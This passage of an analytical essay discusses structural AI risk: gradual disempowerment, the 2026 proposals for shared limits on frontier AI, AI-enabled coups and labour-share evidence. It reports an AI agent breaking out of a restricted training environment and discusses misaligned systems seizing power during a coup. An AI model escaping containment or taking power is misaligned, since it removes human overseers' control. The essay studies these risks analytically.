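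He also argues that the industrial revolution may have helped people because it made their work more productive. Later, educated and free workers became especially valuable in knowledge economies, and powerful states needed educated and supportive citizens. Competition therefore gave governments a reason to treat people well. AI could remove that reason if it replaces more human work than it complements and if governments can manage without their citizens' support. The 2025 account of gradual disempowerment also emphasizes that states depend on their citizens' work and support.

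History supports part of this reply. Early farming states needed peasants' labour, and slave owners needed the labour of enslaved people, but neither treated them well as a result. To be treated well, workers also needed some power to withhold their labour, or had to be more productive when they were free. People can also be treated well without being productive, as in the many rich democracies that give pensions to retired people and legal rights to people who cannot work. Dafoe says only that progress "may be attributable" to the value of human labour, and he does not test this against other explanations, such as political movements and the spread of voting rights.

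Even if he is right about the past, losing economic value would not automatically make people worse off. They might still vote, own property and benefit from enormous wealth. But if people no longer contribute to a state's performance, spending money on them puts it at a competitive disadvantage, like human oversight in the two-firm illustration. A rich state without strong rivals could keep spending that money for a long time, but one in close competition might not be able to unless its rivals did the same. Citizens could demand rules to protect themselves, but their demands would carry less weight if their government no longer needed their support.

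Dafoe thinks the slow pace of value erosion could make it easier to notice and manage than a sudden catastrophe. Google DeepMind later described structural risks in a similar way, as leaving "plenty of time" to respond. But Dafoe also warns that slow change might not attract enough attention before bad values become entrenched.

### The 2026 proposals for shared limits

In 2026, leaders of two major AI companies called for limits that would bind their competitors as well as themselves. Competition is one reason for both proposals, but not the main reason for either.

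In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that AI companies should slow the improvement of their models, mainly to give work on preventing harm time to keep up. He wrote that a commercial race to the bottom can make the risks "more acute", treating competition as something that worsens a danger with other causes.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei called the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but thought that companies could also race to the top. When Anthropic hires someone who chose it for a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those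 companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, good behaviour can sometimes improve a company's performance, and in those cases value erosion does not apply. Rivalry between countries is one reason he opposes a pause, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, mainly to keep humans in control. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even "perfectly aligned AI" might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Altman and Brockman also praise commercial competition for driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent concentrated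 power.

Competition matters more to OpenAI's case for making the limits *shared*. OpenAI argues that common rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). When an AI agent broke out of a restricted training environment in September, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI's argument is close to Dafoe's argument that nobody can refuse alone for long, although the pause shows that one company can refuse for a short time. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

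In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing the race. A limit that suits the leading company can still be a good idea, but the company's interest in it is a reason to have someone else set and enforce it.

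Slowing AI development and limiting AI capability mainly address the danger of increasingly capable AI. Under either proposal, firms could still replace workers with the AI systems that the rules allow, and governments could still use those systems to rely less on citizens.

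## How far gradual disempowerment is a structural risk

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that small, steady improvements in AI could cost humanity its influence over the economy, culture and states without any sudden takeover. They say people keep these systems roughly in line with human wishes through explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and through implicit alignment, which arises because institutions need human labour and thinking to function. For example, a general who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will obey, and some of them may have relatives in the crowd.

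The table matches the argument's six claims to the two directions of influence in the 2019 essay (AI changing structure and structure changing AI) and applies the one-actor test to them.

| Claim | Direction of influence | Would the risk stay about the same if one actor behaved better? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees it | Neither; this is the starting point | Does not apply |
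| 2. They do so because of explicit control and because they need human labour and thinking | Neither; this describes structure before advanced AI | Does not apply |
| 3. As AI replaces people, both safeguards weaken | AI changes structure | Yes for one employer, less clearly for a large state |
| 4. Where a system already rewards harm to people, AI pursues the reward more effectively | Structure changes how AI is used | Usually, since a competitor can take the same opportunity |
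| 5. Losses in one system make losses in the others worse | Both, in a loop | Yes for one firm, but a government might break the loop at home |
| 6. The combined losses could permanently disempower humanity, an existential catastrophe | Neither; this is the result | Yes, if nobody can reverse the losses alone |

The third claim starts from the idea, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention only briefly, that AI can make it more attractive to substitute capital for labour. They see the harm as the lost jobs, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that workers also lose leverage. A firm that needs fewer workers has less to fear from a strike, and a government that collects less tax from wages has less reason to keep wage earners content.

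In the fourth claim, the influence runs the other way. A media company that earns money by holding people's attention already has a reason to exploit their weaknesses, and AI could make it much better at this while doing what the company asked.

Gradual disempowerment is clearly a structural risk when the actor is a single firm. This is less clear for a government, which could tax automated companies and keep people in public jobs. Whether it could sustain these policies alone depends on how closely it competes with other states.

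### What the 2025 argument adds

The 2019 essay has no equivalent of the second claim. In its examples, structure mainly creates pressure towards risky choices. Kulveit and colleagues point out that structure has also protected people, because rulers and employers have always needed them. That protection is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

The fifth claim is also new in this form. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic power shapes political decisions and cultural narratives, and that changes in culture alter how people vote and spend. For example, companies that no longer need many workers could use their profits to lobby against taxes on automation, which would leave the government with less money to support the workers they replaced.

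The losses could also be hard to reverse, because people would need votes, strikes and purchasing power to reverse them, and these would have lost their force. This is the main reason the paper treats disempowerment as an existential risk. The paper also argues that people without influence might eventually be unable to secure the large amounts of land, energy and other resources they need to survive.

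The two works differ most over who makes the decisions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether AI could push capable, well-meaning leaders into dangerous or expensive decisions. The decision-makers are human throughout, and their hope for cooperation depends on leaders realising that they share a danger. In the 2025 argument, AI gradually replaces the decision-makers too. Managers, officials and eventually ministers might keep their titles but approve recommendations they cannot check. A treaty that depends on leaders recognising their common interest is therefore easier to reach early, while they still make the decisions.

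### Shared people and sources

Much like the 2019 essay, the paper opens by describing two familiar kinds of danger and then proposes another. The familiar dangers are deliberate misuse and abrupt, harmful action by misaligned AI. The second is narrower than the 2019 essay's accident risk, which also covers ordinary malfunctions.

The January 2025 version of "Gradual Disempowerment" does not cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 essay. It cites Dafoe's 2015 paper on technological determinism, but that paper is not about AI risk. David Krueger, one of the six authors, is a stronger link. His 2023 post on structural risk recommended a post by Clarke that draws on a talk by Zwetsloot. At least one author therefore knew the idea before writing the paper. This makes some influence plausible, but it does not show that the paper grew out of the essay.

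The International Conference on Machine Learning published a version of the paper in July 2025. This version argues in both its abstract and its blunter title that humanity faces existential risk from gradual disempowerment. It is a position paper, a format for defending a view, and its abstract reports no new data.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) also describes a slow route to catastrophe. It contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster, with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. In a scenario set in 2035, convincing fake media, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and unstable financial markets have worn down trust and security for years before a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents.

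Kasirzadeh's account differs from gradual disempowerment in two ways. Her society breaks down after a triggering event, whereas the economy and the state in the 2025 argument could keep working very efficiently without serving people. Her account also includes a lot of deliberate misuse, by cybercriminals and makers of biological weapons. Stopping one of them would not repair the rest of the damage, so the accumulated weakness is structural even though many of its causes are not. Kasirzadeh does not cite the 2019 essay either, which is another reason not to assume that every similar argument descends from it.

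### Is the mechanism specific enough?

Many readers find the 2025 argument too vague. A commenter on *Gradual disempowerment*, the LessWrong forum post that presented the paper, acknowledged its use of rentier states but wanted more material of that kind. Rentier states are funded largely by income from resources such as oil, so they depend less on taxing their citizens.

Oil states are probably the best existing comparison for governments that depend less on their citizens, but they support the argument only in part. Many oil-rich governments give their citizens little say, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Less dependence on citizens may therefore do most harm where political institutions are already weak. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so we cannot learn from them what happens when a government needs hardly anyone.

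In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises both Kasirzadeh and the 2025 paper in more detail. He thinks both treat technology as the main force in history and people as onlookers. He also objects that their feedback loops always make things worse. In practice, people who feel threatened by a technology organise against it, and their resistance can change how far and how fast it spreads.

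His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. He adds that the workers AI displaces are now often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single global outcome less likely.

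The strength of the feedback matters as much as its direction. If every point of influence people lose over the economy costs them half a point over the state, and vice versa, an initial loss of one point in the economy grows to about 1.3 points and stops. If every lost point cost more than one point elsewhere, the losses would keep growing until people had almost no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues explain why the losses might reinforce each other, but that alone does not show that they would end in disempowerment. Resistance of the kind Jedlička describes would make runaway losses less likely.

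The best reply is that resistance needs leverage. The writers' strike put pressure on the studios because the studios still needed writers. The Luddites had less success, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. He also notes that a failed uprising can entrench the existing order for decades. The 2025 paper predicts that governments with AI-enhanced security forces will be able to contain a revolt, though Jedlička thinks it discusses this too briefly.

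Jedlička agrees with the historian Alex Roland that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Dafoe answered that competition forces them through. If Dafoe is right, different rules in different regions will protect people only while the regions with stricter rules can keep up with their rivals or shelter from them as Japan once did.

Jedlička does not say under what conditions resistance would succeed, so his account has the same gap. He also concedes that some futures may still end in disempowerment. His criticism weakens the case for treating disempowerment as the natural result of current trends, but disempowerment remains a serious possibility.

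A related complaint is that nobody has shown that human influence is falling. Global wealth has grown for decades, and many companies and governments have become better at reaching their goals. Anyone who believes people are losing control should be able to name something measurable that has declined. Candidates that follow from the argument include the share of government revenue that comes from wages, the number of people it takes to run an army, and how often strikes succeed.

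### Does slow change leave enough time?

Google DeepMind's safety paper and Dafoe both describe an advantage of slow change. People could watch for early signs, try out rules in one country and copy those that worked.

It is also easier to delay responding to slow harm. Kasirzadeh argues that gradual risks do not provoke the immediate emotional reaction that a sudden catastrophe does, so the public may respond only when the risks have become critical. She compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor. She also says researchers do not yet know which early warning signs would show that a society was close to a threshold.

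In the 2025 argument, evidence of the problem would improve as AI replaced people, while their ability to act on it declined. Climate change does not pose this difficulty in the same form, because warming does not itself take away anyone's vote. The best time to act on disempowerment would be before the evidence was conclusive, when the people who profit from automation could most easily dismiss the concern.

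"Gradual" describes the size of the steps more than their speed. If AI systems improve quickly and firms adopt them quickly, gradual disempowerment could be complete within a few years without any sudden break.

### Could aligned AI prevent it?

If AI systems reliably do what people want, people could use them to prevent their own disempowerment. An aligned system could forecast the effects of a policy and warn, for example, that a popular tax cut would leave the government dependent on a few companies. Better AI could also help rival firms and states negotiate agreements and check that others were keeping them. On this view, a society would lose control only if it ignored very clear warnings.

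This is a good reply to versions of the argument in which people lose influence because they do not understand what is happening, but it is less convincing where they do understand. An employer's AI might correctly predict that workers will lose their political leverage if every firm automates, and that the employer will go bankrupt if it alone refuses. An AI aligned with the employer would probably still recommend automation.

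Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, although they propose some ways to slow it.

Aligned AI could still help a lot with collective problems. If AI made it easy to verify that a foreign rival was obeying a shared rule, states would have less reason to fear being the only ones to comply. But somebody has to want to agree to the rule in the first place, and people who expect to gain from automation may use equally good AI to avoid such a rule. They may also be able to afford more AI than those who want one.

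### Deliberate seizures of power

Some researchers are more worried about a deliberate seizure of power. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 post by researchers at Forethought, describes the danger that a small group could use AI to take over a country. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, many of whom can refuse. A leader with AI systems loyal only to him would not need their cooperation. Such a coup could happen much faster than gradual disempowerment and would have obvious culprits, so it may seem to deserve attention first.

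A coup is misuse, but the conditions that make it possible could arise without a plot. If armies and ministries replace people with AI to save money or keep up with rivals, they also remove the people who might have refused an illegal order. Stopping one would-be dictator would prevent that coup but leave the same opportunity open to others.

The 2025 paper says little about how gradual disempowerment relates to takeover risk. A reply in the discussion under *Gradual disempowerment*, apparently from one of its authors, concedes that the relationship "isn't very fleshed-out". The writer adds that a large part of the reason for studying gradual disempowerment is the belief that it makes a takeover more likely. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that misaligned systems might take power for themselves during a coup, because the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power and could not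 easily use people to keep it in check.

The comparison also exposes an ambiguity about who loses influence. A few owners might stay in charge of the AI systems that everyone else depends on. Most people would then be disempowered, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control to AI. Humanity would lose control only if the owners also gave it up, perhaps because those who checked their systems' decisions fell behind those who did not.

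No common estimate shows which danger is larger, and their remedies only partly overlap. Rules about who may command military AI would help against both coups and the gradual loss of human soldiers' influence, but they would do nothing for office workers whose employers no longer need them.

### A survey and the labour share

The year before his post on structural risk, Sam Clarke published *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* with two colleagues (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021). They had sent the survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of five scenarios was to have caused it.

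The median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Respondents were told to assume a catastrophe when giving these probabilities, so the answers don't measure how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Respondents disagreed widely and were unsure of their own answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The survey scenario closest to gradual disempowerment was the first part of Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like*, in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure and people permanently lose some influence over the future. It differs because those systems pursue something other than what people care about, while the 2025 argument is meant to hold even if each system does what its users ask. The survey did not cover that possibility. It does show that by 2020 many specialists were looking beyond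 a single hostile superintelligence, since 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for that scenario after entering the field. A co-author later advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt", partly because the scenarios could overlap.

In the US national accounts, employee pay and benefits make up roughly half of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. That share is well below its level around 1970, though much of the decline came long before today's AI systems.

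A falling share fits the third claim, but it could have other causes. Gross income includes an allowance for equipment that wears out, so heavy spending on computer chips that last only a few years can lower labour's share even if no firm replaces a worker. The figure also leaves out what self-employed people earn. Pay can also rise while the share falls. If total income grew by 10% and employees' share fell from 51% to 50%, their total pay would rise by about 8%.

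The link between a falling wage share and a loss of political influence is weaker still. Citizens keep their votes when wages fall as a share of income, and an economy that pays about half its income to employees still depends heavily on them. To show a loss of influence, researchers would need evidence that governments had become less responsive to ordinary people because governments or firms needed them less.

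Influence could also fall while the labour share stayed the same. Soldiers and police officers earn a small part of a country's total pay, so a government could replace most of them with AI and the labour share would hardly change.
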